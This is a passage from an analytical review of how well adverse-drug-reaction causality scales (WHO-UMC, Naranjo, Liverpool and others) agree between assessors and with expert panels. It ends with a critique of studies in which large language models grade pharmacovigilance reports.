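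Mittal's reports were more evenly divided. Both scales rated 134 "probable" and 42 "possible", and the agreement expected by chance was about 0.60. The remaining 24 were all "possible" under the WHO-UMC system and "probable" on the Naranjo scale, like the case of the confused man. None differed in the other direction. Alternative causes seem the most likely explanation, but a published abstract can't show whether they account for all 24.

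In the study by Shukla and colleagues, the committee graded 63% of the reports "certain", whereas the pharmacologists found one "definite" reaction in 842. The scales could have matched on at most 34% of reports, which would have limited an unweighted kappa to about 0.19. The mismatch arose partly because the Naranjo scale makes "definite" hard to reach. But the Uppsala Monitoring Centre also expects very few reports to meet its own "stringent definition" of "certain", so I would not expect another committee reading the same files to give that grade to nearly two-thirds of them. The low kappa probably reflects this committee's habits as much as any difference between the scales.

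### What the records leave out

Staff had completed the report forms that Belhekar and colleagues used, but few of the reactions had usable information on rechallenge, placebo, dose, earlier exposure or objective evidence, the subjects of half the Naranjo questions. If those five questions score 0 and nobody found a toxic drug level, a known reaction that began after the drug and improved when the patient stopped it has three possible totals. It scores 3 if there is another possible cause, 4 if nobody knows, and 6 if the doctors have excluded other causes. Only a score of 6 counts as "probable", so it isn't surprising that almost all the reactions were rated "possible".

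Such gaps are common, as Murali and colleagues found at their children's hospital, but they don't always lead to different grades. A report that leaves out what happened after the patient stopped the drug will often be graded "possible" on both scales. If the report describes the recovery but leaves out everything else, the WHO-UMC grade can still be "probable" while the Naranjo total stays below 5, as with the woman's headaches.

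Better records might therefore improve agreement, and some evidence for this comes from intensive care. *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, by Varallo and colleagues, cites a 2012 study by Kane-Gill and colleagues that found strong agreement among three methods in that setting. It attributes the agreement to the constant monitoring of critically ill patients, which produces detailed charts. But the 2012 study also had a single assessor, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement came from the records.

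### Merged categories and the final count

Researchers also have to decide what to do with the two WHO-UMC categories that have no counterpart on the Naranjo scale. Rana and colleagues kept their one unclassifiable reaction in the comparison, so it had to count as a disagreement. Combining it with "unlikely" or leaving it out would also have been defensible.

Merging the upper categories matters more. If "certain" and "probable" become one grade in the data from Shukla and colleagues, the highest possible agreement rises from 34% to 89%. Merging them also makes practical sense because surveys of drug reactions usually count both. The table shows how many cases each scale would contribute to such a survey.

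| Cases | WHO-UMC: "certain" or "probable" | Naranjo: "definite" or "probable" |
|---|---|---|
| Rana and colleagues, 36 | 97% | 33% |
| Gupta and Kumar, 21 | 90% | 81% |
| Shukla and colleagues, 842 | 84% | 75% |
| Sunitha and Parvathy, 172 | 79% | 78% |
| Mittal, 200 | 67% | 79% |

In the children's study, one scale would have given such a survey nearly three times as many reactions as the other. In Mittal's hospital, the Naranjo scale would have given the higher count, so no fixed correction converts one count into the other. The two scales graded 36 of Sunitha and Parvathy's 172 reports differently, but the differences cancelled out in the count, so the totals are almost identical.

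Belhekar and colleagues warn that in clinical research the choice of method could alter a drug's apparent safety profile. They also cite several studies that count anything graded "possible" or higher as a drug reaction. By that looser standard the scales would nearly always agree, and in Mittal's sample they would agree on all 200 reports. But the count would then include every patient like the confused man, whose illness may have had nothing to do with the drug.

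### One team or two

If the same people apply both scales, an assessor who has just called a case "probable" may answer the next set of questions with that grade in mind. Shukla and colleagues used separate teams to avoid this, and argue that studies with a single team overestimate agreement. But separate teams can also disagree simply because they are different people. The study's two teams, a committee and a pair of pharmacologists, might have differed considerably even if both had used the Naranjo scale. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible reason for their low kappa.

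The paper also suggests that kappas may be higher elsewhere because the samples were smaller. This is a mistake, since a small sample makes kappa less certain but does not raise it. The smallest sample the paper cites, 36 reactions in children, had a kappa even lower than the paper's own.

Waiting between the two gradings is a reasonable compromise. Shukla and colleagues describe a study by Goyal and colleagues in which one assessor graded 1,229 reactions to blood-pressure drugs with one method, then with the other three months later. Kappa was 0.669. The assessor is unlikely to have remembered so many grades for three months, so memory probably doesn't explain the agreement, although the narrow range of drugs may have raised it. The figure is in some doubt because Shukla and colleagues also give 0.669 for an earlier study by Rehan and colleagues, for which Belhekar and colleagues report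 0.214, so a number may have been copied into the wrong place.

A consensus grade removes some of the noise, because two people are likely to catch each other's slips. Yarnold treats agreement between these grades as an upper bound on what to expect in practice. That is a sensible way to read Mittal's 0.70, but it is not a strict limit, since the Pune figure is higher. A consensus grade also doesn't show how often the two assessors differed before they talked, which matters to a hospital with one pharmacist.

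None of these designs fully isolates the effect of the scale. In a better design, several assessors would grade every case with both scales, months apart and in random order. Researchers would then compare the differences between each person's two grades with the differences between assessors using the same scale.

Behera and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.735 between the two scales and a kappa of 0.45. In Yogyakarta the correlation was 0.501 and kappa was 0.384. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a fairly high correlation with a middling kappa would be expected if the scales ranked cases in much the same order but had different cutoffs between categories. Mittal's 24 disagreements, all in the same direction, also fit that explanation.

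Behera and colleagues also tested a third method, an updated logistic one that calculates a probability. It agreed better with the Naranjo scale (kappa 0.606) than with the WHO-UMC system (0.405). They concluded that methods based on scores and probabilities are less prone to subjective variation than expert judgement, but the kappas don't establish this. The logistic method and the Naranjo scale may agree because both combine weighted answers, and agreement between methods is weak evidence of how much assessors vary when they use the same one.

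### Adding the Liverpool tool

The Liverpool tool matched the older scales poorly in both studies that included it.

| Pair of methods | Sunitha and Parvathy | Gupta and Kumar |
|---|---|---|
| WHO-UMC and Naranjo | 0.511 | −0.122 |
| WHO-UMC and Liverpool | 0.037 | −0.161 |
| Naranjo and Liverpool | 0.128 | 0.133 |

The Liverpool tool gave lower grades than the other scales in one study and higher grades than the Naranjo scale in another. Sunitha and Parvathy graded 66% of reports "possible" with the Liverpool tool, but more than 70% "probable" on each of the other scales. Gupta and Kumar graded cases mainly "probable" with the Liverpool tool and a third of them "definite", compared with none "definite" on the Naranjo scale.

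In the data from Gallagher and colleagues, the doctors who wrote 37 published reports had graded 14% of them "possible" and 8% "definite" with the Naranjo scale. When the Liverpool investigators graded the same reports with their own tool, a flowchart, the shares were 26% and 21%. The flowchart could produce both increases, since doubt about the underlying disease can send a case to "possible" and an earlier reaction to the same drug can send it to "definite". Different people graded the reports each time, so the tool may not be the only cause.

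Sunitha and Parvathy recommend using the WHO-UMC system and the Naranjo scale together because these two agreed moderately well, while the Liverpool tool agreed with neither. This is a weak reason, since two scales can agree because they have the same flaw, and a tool that disagrees with both is not necessarily wrong.

### Ten methods in one hospital

The São Paulo study applied more methods to the same cases than any of the other studies. Varallo and colleagues found 29 methods in the literature and excluded 19. They could not obtain the articles for seven, and six had grades with no equivalent in the other methods. The rest either covered only specific reactions or required information that assessors in Brazil do not need. Four assessors (the hospital pharmacist and three trained students) each graded 44 cases with the remaining ten methods, giving 1,760 grades in total.

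Most of the methods are named after their authors. The kappas for individual students measure agreement with the pharmacist, whose grades served as the reference.

| Method | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | All four assessors (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-UMC | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.36 (0.10–0.53) |
| Emanueli | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.36 (0.21–0.53) |
| Mashford | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.33 (0.21–0.50) |
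| Blanc | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.29 (0.19–0.42) |
| Liverpool | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.29 (0.17–0.43) |
| Jones | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.27 (0.12–0.46) |
| Karch and Lasagna | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.23 (0.12–0.37) |
| Naranjo | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.20 (0.08–0.39) |
| Kramer | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 (0.09–0.34) |
| Venulet | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.15 (0.05–0.28) |

These figures all measure agreement between people. Varallo and colleagues could have compared the methods with one another, since each assessor graded each case ten times, but they didn't report doing so. The study therefore can't be added to the nine above, and its low kappas are not evidence that the WHO-UMC system and the Naranjo scale disagree.

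The study gives an unusually direct view of how assessor and method interact. With the Jones method, one student matched the pharmacist moderately well (kappa 0.54) and another did little better than chance (0.09). With the Mashford method, the first student scored 0.26 and the second 0.54. The WHO-UMC system varied least between students of the ten methods, with a difference of 0.09 between the best and worst. However, individual kappas from 44 cases are imprecise, and the confidence intervals for all ten methods overlap.

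Varallo and colleagues nevertheless judged the WHO-UMC system the most consistent method for hospitals. The Emanueli method had the same overall kappa, but they set it aside because its very simple yes/no structure might label too many events as drug reactions. They favoured the WHO-UMC system partly because its "conditional" and "unassessable" categories also grade the quality of the report. But before calculating kappa, they had grouped every method's grades into "definite", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", none of which describes the quality of a report.

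## Senior experts as the standard of correctness

Comparing two scales shows how often their grades differ, but not which grades are right. To judge that, researchers would need a set of cases whose cause they already knew, and no such set exists for most suspected reactions. Yarnold notes that nobody has validated WHO-UMC or Naranjo ratings. Naranjo and colleagues claimed several kinds of validity for their scale, but based none of these claims on cases with a known cause. Mouton and colleagues concede that without a gold standard they can't tell whether a method that tends to give "probable" ratings is better or worse than one that tends to give "definite" ratings.

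Researchers usually test a scale by comparing its results with the opinion of experienced specialists, which they treat as correct. The value of the test depends on how good the specialists' judgement is, and they often disagree with one another.

### Why nobody can check the answer

Lane and colleagues define a drug as the cause of an event if the event would not have occurred as and when it did without the drug. To apply this definition to the invented patient with the rash, an assessor would need to know how the same week would have gone if she had never taken the antibiotic. Nobody can observe that week, and Lane and colleagues write, "There are no good tests for drug causation."

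A prediction is easier to check than a claim that a drug caused last week's rash, because only the prediction can be compared with a later outcome. Suppose a method gives a patient a 25% chance of reacting again within 24 hours of taking the drug. A day later, assessors can see whether she did, and after many such patients they can tell whether 25% was about right.

Groups of patients provide a partial substitute. If patients who take a drug are otherwise similar to patients who don't, the share of events due to the drug follows from how often the event occurs in each group:

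share due to the drug = (rate with the drug − rate without it) / rate with the drug

If 60 in 1,000 patients on an antibiotic develop a rash, compared with 20 in 1,000 similar patients not taking it, the drug is responsible for about 40 of the 60 rashes, or two thirds. There is no way to tell from these figures which 40. If assessors using a scale rated only five of the 60 "probable" or higher, they would be missing most of the reactions caused by the drug. If they rated exactly 40 that highly, they might still have chosen the wrong patients.

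Venning's review of 52 first reports of suspected reactions, all from 1963, used another kind of outside check. Where reasonable doubt remained, Venning consulted three textbooks on drug reactions to see whether anyone had verified the suspicion in the following 18 years. This tests whether a drug can cause a reaction, not whether it did so in a particular patient. For example, a virus can give someone a rash while she is taking a drug that causes rashes in other people.

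Researchers could use rechallenge to check the grades given to individual patients' events. They could remove the rechallenge result from each file, have assessors grade what is left, and see whether the events with higher grades came back more often. But rechallenge is so rare that the patients with a result would be an unusual group.

### Five experts and 150 cases

Specialists' disagreements about adverse drug reactions were on record before the Naranjo scale existed. *The ambiguity of adverse drug reactions* (Koch-Weser, Sellers and Zacest, 1977) reported such disagreements, and Sellers later helped develop the scale. According to Mouton and colleagues' summary, expert clinical pharmacologists assessed case reports independently and disagreed about whether a drug had caused the event, whether drugs had interacted, and whether the reaction had contributed to the patient's admission, length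 of stay or death. Several of these questions share the difficulty of the first, because they ask what would have happened without the reaction.

In 2005 a French group published a more exact measurement. Five senior experts, working separately and without a drug reaction scale, assessed 150 randomly drawn pairs of a drug and a suspected reaction. For each pair, each expert marked the probability that the drug was the cause on a 100-millimetre line from 0 to 1. The researchers then divided the line into seven levels and calculated kappa for each level and overall.

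| Level | Probability | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 0–0.05 | 0.40 |
| Unlikely | 0.06–0.25 | 0.03 |
| Doubtful | 0.26–0.45 | 0.03 |
| Unassessable | 0.46–0.55 | −0.01 |
| Plausible | 0.56–0.75 | 0.13 |
| Likely | 0.76–0.95 | 0.32 |
| Certain | 0.96–1 | 0.30 |
| All levels | 0–1 | 0.20 |

The overall kappa of 0.20 was better than chance but still "poor" on Altman's scale. Dividing the marks into levels probably makes the experts appear to disagree more than they did. Marks at 0.54 and 0.58, four millimetres apart, fall into different levels, while marks at 0.57 and 0.74 fall into the same one. An intraclass correlation calculated from the original marks would have avoided this problem.

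The boundaries can't explain why agreement differed between levels, though. "Excluded" and "certain" are the narrowest levels on the line, so they should be the easiest to miss, yet the experts agreed on them better than on any of the four middle levels. They could often recognise a very strong or very weak case against a drug, but one expert's rating of "doubtful" was almost no help in predicting whether another would choose it for the same case.

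This is a serious problem for using experts as the standard, because ordinary reports rarely have strong evidence either way. The French group concluded that assessors need a step-by-step consensus procedure for such cases and suggested the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds.

### Agreement on the separate criteria

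Experts who disagree about the conclusion might still agree about the evidence. The same group tested this in a smaller study, *Inter‐expert agreement of seven criteria in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions* (Arimone, Miremont‐Salamé and colleagues, 2007). Five senior experts assessed 31 pairs, again giving a probability for each, and also judged seven separate criteria.

Kappa for the probability was only 0.05. It was 0.09 for risk factors, which could have been chance, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.38 for five other criteria. The experts agreed well on just one criterion, with a kappa of 0.64. It covered reactions at the place where the patient had applied the drug, toxic levels in the blood, and validated tests. Such findings may need less interpretation than the other criteria, but they don't guarantee agreement, since the Cape Town assessors disagreed on the Liverpool tool's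 similar question about objective evidence.

In the smaller study, "doubtful" was the only level with significant agreement, at 0.32, although it had been near zero in the larger study. The 31 pairs averaged only four or five for each of the seven levels, so a few cases could have produced this reversal. The larger study's 150 pairs are better evidence about which levels are hard. Both studies found low agreement overall.

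Arimone and colleagues recommended giving less weight to criteria on which experts agree poorly. That makes sense for a criterion nobody can judge reliably, since it would add mostly noise. But a criterion can be hard to judge and still be the most important one in the case. For the invented man who became confused on an opioid, the grade depends on whether his infection could explain the confusion, and assessors will disagree about that. They will all agree that the confusion began after the first dose, but this would also be true if the infection had caused it. Giving less weight to the infection would bring their totals closer together by discounting most of what they disagree about.

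### Testing the scales against a consensus

A panel can discuss each case until its members agree, which at least gives one answer per case. In 2013 several of the same French researchers used expert consensus as the standard for 59 pairs chosen at random from reports to the national drug-monitoring system. Members of a drug-monitoring unit assessed the same pairs with the Naranjo scale, the Liverpool tool and the group's own logistic method, which uses statistical weights to turn an assessor's answers into a probability from 0 to 1.

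The researchers' two main measures were sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is how often a method attributed an event to the drug when the experts did, and specificity is how often it attributed an event to something else when the experts did. The logistic method gives a probability, but the two scales include a "possible" category that could count for or against the drug, so the researchers calculated the results both ways.

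The published percentages imply that the experts judged the drug responsible in 50 cases and not responsible in nine. The number of matches and the kappas below follow from those counts.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Matches with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic method | 0.96 (48 of 50) | 0.56 (5 of 9) | 53 of 59 | 0.57 |
| Naranjo or Liverpool, "possible" counted for the drug | 1.00 (50 of 50) | 0.11 (1 of 9) | 51 of 59 | 0.17 |
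| Naranjo or Liverpool, "possible" counted against it | 0.42 (21 of 50) | 0.89 (8 of 9) | 29 of 59 | 0.14 |

The Naranjo scale and the Liverpool tool had identical results, each giving 36 "possible" grades and one lower grade. The Liverpool tool gave a few more "definite" grades, but these counted the same as "probable".

An assessor who blamed the drug every time would have matched the experts in 50 of the 59 cases (85%), only one fewer than the scales did when "possible" counted as blaming the drug. The grade "possible" was particularly uninformative, since the experts blamed the drug in 29 of the 36 cases with that grade (81%), close to the rate for the whole sample. Higher grades were more informative, since the experts blamed the drug in 21 of the 22 cases with a higher grade.

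The logistic method agreed most closely with the experts, but its specificity was estimated from only nine cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.86. The researchers were also testing their own method. They had introduced an earlier version in 2006, citing its agreement with experts' judgement, so one would more or less expect a good match with another expert panel.

A good match with the panel also doesn't show that the method is right more often. Suppose the panel tends to blame drugs too readily in patients who take many of them. A method will then score higher if it repeats this error than if it judges those cases correctly.

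A panel improves less on its individual members when they make the same mistakes. If each of five experts is right in 70% of cases, and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right in 84%. But if all five wrongly learned from the same textbook that a drug is harmless, the vote will repeat that error. Discussion can correct slips, but it can also lead junior members to defer to senior ones. These limits apply to any test that uses a panel as its benchmark, including tests of software. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, for example, used a majority vote of three experts.

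A consensus also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed at first. They may settle on a probability of 0.70 because all of them began near that figure, or because their first estimates ranged from 0.40 to 0.95 and they compromised. Giving the same files to two separate panels would be a useful check. If the panels reached different conclusions, neither could serve as a standard for judging a scale.

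### Whether disagreement is a fault

In a 1989 paper, Tom Hutchinson and David Lane questioned the goal of maximising agreement. As Mouton and colleagues present the argument, a grade expresses the assessor's uncertainty about the evidence, not an inherent quality of the reaction. Disagreement between assessors is therefore valuable information, and a method designed to maximise agreement suppresses it.

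The 1986 report by Lane and colleagues gives the theory of probability behind this view, following the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If a ticket pays one dollar when the drug caused the reaction, an assessor's probability that it did is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. Two assessors with different experience can set different prices without either reasoning badly.

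An assessor can still be inconsistent. If she gives a probability of 0.25 that a reaction will recur within 24 hours and also 0.25 that it will not, and sells a one-dollar bet on each outcome at those odds, someone can buy both bets for 50 cents and be certain of collecting a dollar. But the rules of probability only require her probabilities to be consistent with each other, not with anyone else's.

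On this view, a single agreed grade such as "possible" can hide whether the assessors disagreed, which a regulator needs to know. If five assessors all put a case at 0.5, they probably need more data. If they put it at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is the same, but they seem to know or assume different things, and asking them why may be more useful than another laboratory test.

Agreement still matters because regulators and researchers have to combine grades from many people. If the grade depends on who applied the method, a rise in "probable" reports may only mean that a monitoring centre has a new assessor. Two surveys can find different rates of drug reactions in similar hospitals because their assessors have different habits. A company whose drug received a bad grade could fairly object that another assessor would have been more lenient. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge the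 criticism but still use agreement to measure how repeatable a method is.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Lane and Hutchinson themselves put repeatability first among six criteria for a good method. Lane and colleagues restate all six, and the right-hand column below applies them to the Naranjo scale.

| Criterion | What it requires | The Naranjo scale |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same information leads to the same result | Varies widely between studies |
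| Explicitness | The assessor states what she knows and how sure she is of it | Allows "do not know", but no degrees of doubt |
| Transparency | The assessor can see how the information led to the result | Met, since she adds up the points herself |
| Completeness | Any relevant fact can affect the result | Has no place for how common the event is in untreated patients |
| Balance between causes | Each finding is compared under the drug and under other causes | Adds a point for improvement, however likely recovery was anyway |
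| No preset limits | Any finding can be decisive if it is strong enough | No answer can add more than two points |

Repeatability requires assessors to reach the same result only when they have the same information. Assessors who know different things about a drug may reach different results, but explicitness requires them to record why. If they know the same things and still reach different results, the method is at fault. This is true of some of the disagreement over the Naranjo question about alternative causes, because assessors can view the evidence the same way and differ only over whether it justifies "no" or "do not know".

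The two kinds are hard to separate in practice. Experts judge a file partly from years of past cases, which they can't write down in full, so they never have exactly the same information. Lane and colleagues also admitted that their Bayesian method was not yet specified well enough to be repeatable, although they thought it met the other five criteria in principle. A drug-monitoring centre could keep some of the benefit of both positions by having assessors grade separately and publishing the spread of their grades along with the final one.

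### Agreement without information

Assessors can easily reach perfect agreement if their grades don't have to be accurate. If a hospital required them to grade every case "possible", any two assessors would agree on every case, now and a year from now, but the grades would contain no information about any patient.

Kappa gives some protection against this rule, because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. But a slightly different rule produces a perfect kappa. Suppose the hospital grades a case "probable" if the patient's surname begins with A to M and "possible" otherwise. If half the patients fall in each group, chance agreement is 0.50 and actual agreement is 1, so kappa is 1. If the drug was responsible in 60 of 100 cases, the rule will on average call 30 of those 60 "probable", along with 20 of the other 40. Patients whose illness the drug caused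 are therefore no more likely to be graded "probable" than the others.

No real scale is this bad, but any of them can contain elements that work the same way. A question makes assessors' grades more alike without making them more accurate if everyone answers it identically and the answer would be the same whatever the cause.

Disagreement is more informative about accuracy than agreement is. If each case has one correct grade, which Hutchinson and Lane would dispute, at least one assessor is wrong whenever two differ. In Cape Town, pairs of assessors using the Liverpool tool differed on 26 of 48 cases, so at least 26 of their 96 grades (27%) were wrong. With the WHO-UMC system they differed on 14 cases, so at least 14 grades (15%) were wrong. These are minimums, because two assessors who agree can share a mistake. The WHO-UMC grades could have been less accurate than the Liverpool grades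 if assessors using the WHO-UMC system were wrong together often enough on the 34 cases where they agreed.

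## Language models applying the Naranjo scale

Drug regulators receive far more reports than people can grade by hand. The US Food and Drug Administration's reporting system received more than two million in 2025, up from 781,619 in 2011, according to Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*. The assessors in Pune spent 14 minutes on each case with the Naranjo scale. At that pace, grading two million reports would take about 260 people working full time for a year.

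Researchers have therefore tested whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do the grading. Using the same model for every report would also remove the differences between assessors, provided the model answers consistently. Maurizio Sessa of the University of Copenhagen co-wrote four of the five studies discussed here, so their results are not fully independent.

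### From 34% to 63%

Abate, Poncato and colleagues (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports*, gave two general-purpose models 150 reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The study used the World Health Organization's algorithm for vaccines, which differs from the WHO-UMC system. A model adhered to the algorithm if it followed the questions in order and answered them as a human expert had. GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 34% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 7%. Agreement with the expert was higher, at 71% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 53% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

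*Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) instead tested several smaller models, trained on medical text, with the Naranjo scale. It used 150 reports, 140 of them about drugs other than vaccines. The best model matched the experts' final category in 63.3% of cases. The paper describes this as almost double the earlier 34%, but the two figures measure different things. A model could reach the right Naranjo category despite answering several questions wrongly, which would have failed the adherence test.

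The best model matched the experts' total Naranjo score in only 36 of the 150 reports. In about 55 of the other 114, its category also differed from the experts'. Heckmann and colleagues argue that the differences in score were usually one or two points, but their own figures don't support their claim that these differences almost never changed the category.

The paper also reports a value of 0.644 for Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa. A statistic that corrects for chance can't be higher than the raw agreement, which was 0.633. The 0.644 may be the raw agreement for only the 149 reports that the model could assess, since 96 matches among them would give that value. This leaves no usable estimate of how far the model's agreement exceeded chance.

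The two human assessors, a pharmacist and a senior doctor at the drug company Novo Nordisk, gave the same answer to all ten Naranjo questions for each of the 150 reports. No other team described here has come near that level of agreement over 1,500 answers. Heckmann and colleagues treat it as the highest agreement the models could be expected to reach, but two assessors working independently would be very unlikely to reach it.

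The same model matched the experts in only 23.3% of cases when it used what the paper calls the WHO-UMC algorithm. The paper's description fits the vaccine algorithm instead, so the result is weak evidence about the WHO-UMC system.

Ha and colleagues tested versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 on the WHO-UMC definitions, with several styles of instruction. They used the 337 grades on which their experts had reached a kappa of 0.76. Kappa between the models and the experts' majority grade ranged from 0.37 to 0.64. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 80%, compared with 61% for answering "unlikely" every time.

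The best version had an F1 score of at least 0.79 for "certain", "probable" and "unlikely", but only 0.29 for "possible". An F1 score of 1 means the model found every case in a category and added no wrong ones. The low score for "possible" is a serious weakness because it is one of the two most common grades in ordinary reports.

Ha and colleagues also ran each model five times on every case. The most consistent version had a kappa of 0.92 between its own runs, but only 0.64 with the experts. Many of its errors therefore recurred from run to run, so running it again would not have revealed them.

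### GPT-5.2 on 723 reports

In July 2026, Heckmann and colleagues tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.2 on 723 reports that people had graded with the Naranjo scale. The graders, three master's students in pharmaceutical sciences and a senior doctor from Novo Nordisk, settled their disagreements by discussion. Their consensus has the usual weaknesses of an expert benchmark, but the model's grades were far from it.

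The model's average total was 2.88, close to the experts' 2.51. But the correlation between their totals was 0.08, so the model's total explained less than 1% of the variation in the experts' totals. In a random subset of 100 reports, the model and the experts chose the same category for 45. The model rated 31 of the 100 "probable", a grade the experts never used. If the model rated none "definite", kappa calculated from the published counts is between about 0.04 and 0.15.

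GPT-5.2 matched the experts more often on every question than the best medical model in the May study did, but its final categories matched less often (45% compared with 63.3%). The two studies used different reports, which may explain part of the difference. The scoring also matters, because an error on timing or alternative causes moves the total by two or three points, while errors on several other questions can each move it by only one.

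### Choosing the setting after seeing the answer

Heckmann and colleagues then tried to improve the result by changing the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. At 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and at 2, the maximum, its choices vary much more. A search procedure tried different temperatures and scored the answers by how closely they matched the experts' scores and written reasons. Agreement rose from 45% to 72%.

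They repeated the search with a second way of scoring the match, using two search procedures. The table shows how many of the 100 reports ended up in the experts' category.

| Setting | "Doubtful" (35 reports) | "Possible" (65 reports) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| First search | 23 | 49 | 72 |
| Second scoring method, same search procedure | 27 | 37 | 64 |
| Second scoring method, different search procedure | 28 | 33 | 61 |
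| Answering "possible" every time | 0 | 65 | 65 |

The best search beat the fixed answer by seven reports, and the other two did worse than it.

Even the 72% depends on the experts' answers, which nobody would have in practice. When the researchers ran 100 reports at ten temperatures, the average match hardly changed from one temperature to another. They attribute the gain to temperatures that suited individual cases, but finding those temperatures required the experts' answers.

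Selecting answers this way can raise agreement without improving judgement. Suppose a program ignores the report and tosses a coin to choose between "doubtful" and "possible". It will match the experts half the time. If someone runs it twice on each report and keeps whichever answer matches, it will match them 75% of the time, and with five runs 97%.

A new report has no expert answer to compare against, so the method could work only if something in the report predicted the right temperature. Heckmann and colleagues leave the search for such features to future work. They would then have to choose a rule using one set of reports and test it on another. In 25 cases that they ran repeatedly, answers at lower temperatures tended to match the experts' slightly better, which favours leaving the temperature near 0 for every report.

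Ha and colleagues ran their best model several times and took the most common answer, a method that needs no experts. The model's kappa was 0.640 with this vote and 0.641 without it.

### Four agents and a human scorer

*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, October 2026) describes a study that divided the work among four "agents", each a language model with its own task. One agent summarised published research and another checked the drug's label. A third decided whether the reported event was a sign, which others can observe, or a symptom, which only the patient feels. The last agent wrote an assessment of the case.

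The final Naranjo categories matched the experts' in 79.4% of 1,562 drug-event pairs, with a kappa of 0.587. An assessor who always answered "doubtful" would have matched in 56%. The agreement with the experts was better than GPT-5.2 achieved in July, but it does not measure what software can do alone, because a junior human assessor read the agents' notes and scored each question.

A junior assessor had also written the first version of the experts' grades, which a senior expert then reviewed. The paper's wording suggests that this junior assessor was the same one who scored the reports with the agents' notes. If so, some of the agreement is between one person's two readings of the same report. The study had no comparison in which the assessor rescored the reports without the notes, so it can't show how much the agents contributed.

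As in São Paulo, many of the pairs came from the same reports. There were only 215 reports, and one supplied 371 pairs, almost a quarter of the total.

Lopez and colleagues also gave a model examples of how experts had graded similar cases. In 60 pairs, agreement with the experts rose from 65% to 83% on alternative causes and from 18% to 100% on objective evidence. But the researchers had chosen these pairs because the first scores disagreed with the experts on at least one of three questions, so the scores had more room to improve than to get worse. The examples also came from the same 215 reports, though never from the report being assessed. The researchers could not confirm from their records that the improved scores were the model's original output.

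### 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.27

Alternative causes were again the hardest question. The scores based on the agents' notes matched the experts' in 85.4% of pairs, but kappa was only 0.269. Rearranging the kappa formula gives the agreement expected by chance:

chance agreement = (0.854 − 0.269) / (1 − 0.269) = 0.585 / 0.731 ≈ 0.80

So the two sets of scores would have matched on about 80% of pairs even if they had been unrelated. The paper does not include the full table of answers, but the following counts reproduce its agreement, kappa and average scores.

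| Alternative cause? | Experts: yes | Experts: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the agents: yes | 1,279 | 205 | 1,484 |
| With the agents: no | 23 | 55 | 78 |
| Total | 1,302 | 260 | 1,562 |

Chance agreement is this high because the experts answered "yes" for 83% of pairs and the agent-assisted assessor for 95%.

The agents and their human scorer matched the experts on 1,334 pairs, only 32 more than the 1,302 they would have matched by always answering "yes" to the question about other causes. In the 260 pairs where the experts found no other cause, they agreed with the experts on just 55 (21%). These pairs matter most to a drug-monitoring centre, because ruling out other causes strengthens the evidence that the drug caused the reaction, and each mistake lowered the total Naranjo score by three points.

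The July study shows the same pattern. GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts about alternative causes in 74.1% of reports, with a kappa of 0.18.

### Agreement about blank fields

When a report leaves a field blank, two assessors will usually both answer "do not know", score 0 and agree perfectly.

In October, five of the nine questions that Lopez and colleagues compared had 100% agreement because every answer on both sides was 0, which leaves kappa undefined. These questions covered rechallenge, placebo, toxic drug levels, dose and earlier reactions. The same happened with three questions in the July study. Agreement between GPT-5.2 and the experts averaged about 87% across that study's nine questions, even though their total scores were almost unrelated.

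Blank fields can greatly inflate agreement. On the question about timing, agreement was 96.8% in October, but nearly all of that came from pairs that both sides scored 0. The published averages imply that at least one side gave a score other than 0 in only about 75 pairs, and that the two sides agreed on roughly 25 of them. Agreement was therefore about one in three when at least one side thought the report contained an answer.

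GPT-5.2's scores differed from the experts' much more often on the question about timing. The experts scored this question 0 in 99% of reports because dates were missing, while the model often scored it 2, on the assumption that the event had followed the drug. Agreement was 63.6%, whereas scoring every report 0 would have given 99%. The disagreement is about whether an assessor may fill in a missing fact, and the model's assumption is reasonable. The drug company specialists whom Heckmann and colleagues consulted pointed out that a report of an event that came before the drug would not be a side-effect report.

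The two Copenhagen protocols also differ on how to score a report that mentions no other cause. In July, experts could answer "no" and award 2 points. Under the October protocol, the answer should be "do not know". Its written rules also require an examination finding or a test result as objective evidence, whereas the instructions to GPT-5.2 were to assume that someone had confirmed any observable sign.

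A report that says only that a patient taking a drug had a rash can receive three different grades if the drug's label doesn't mention rashes.

| Question | July rules, timing unknown | July rules, timing assumed | October's written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reports | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Timing | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Alternative causes | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Objective evidence | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | 3, "possible" | 5, "probable" | 0, "doubtful" |

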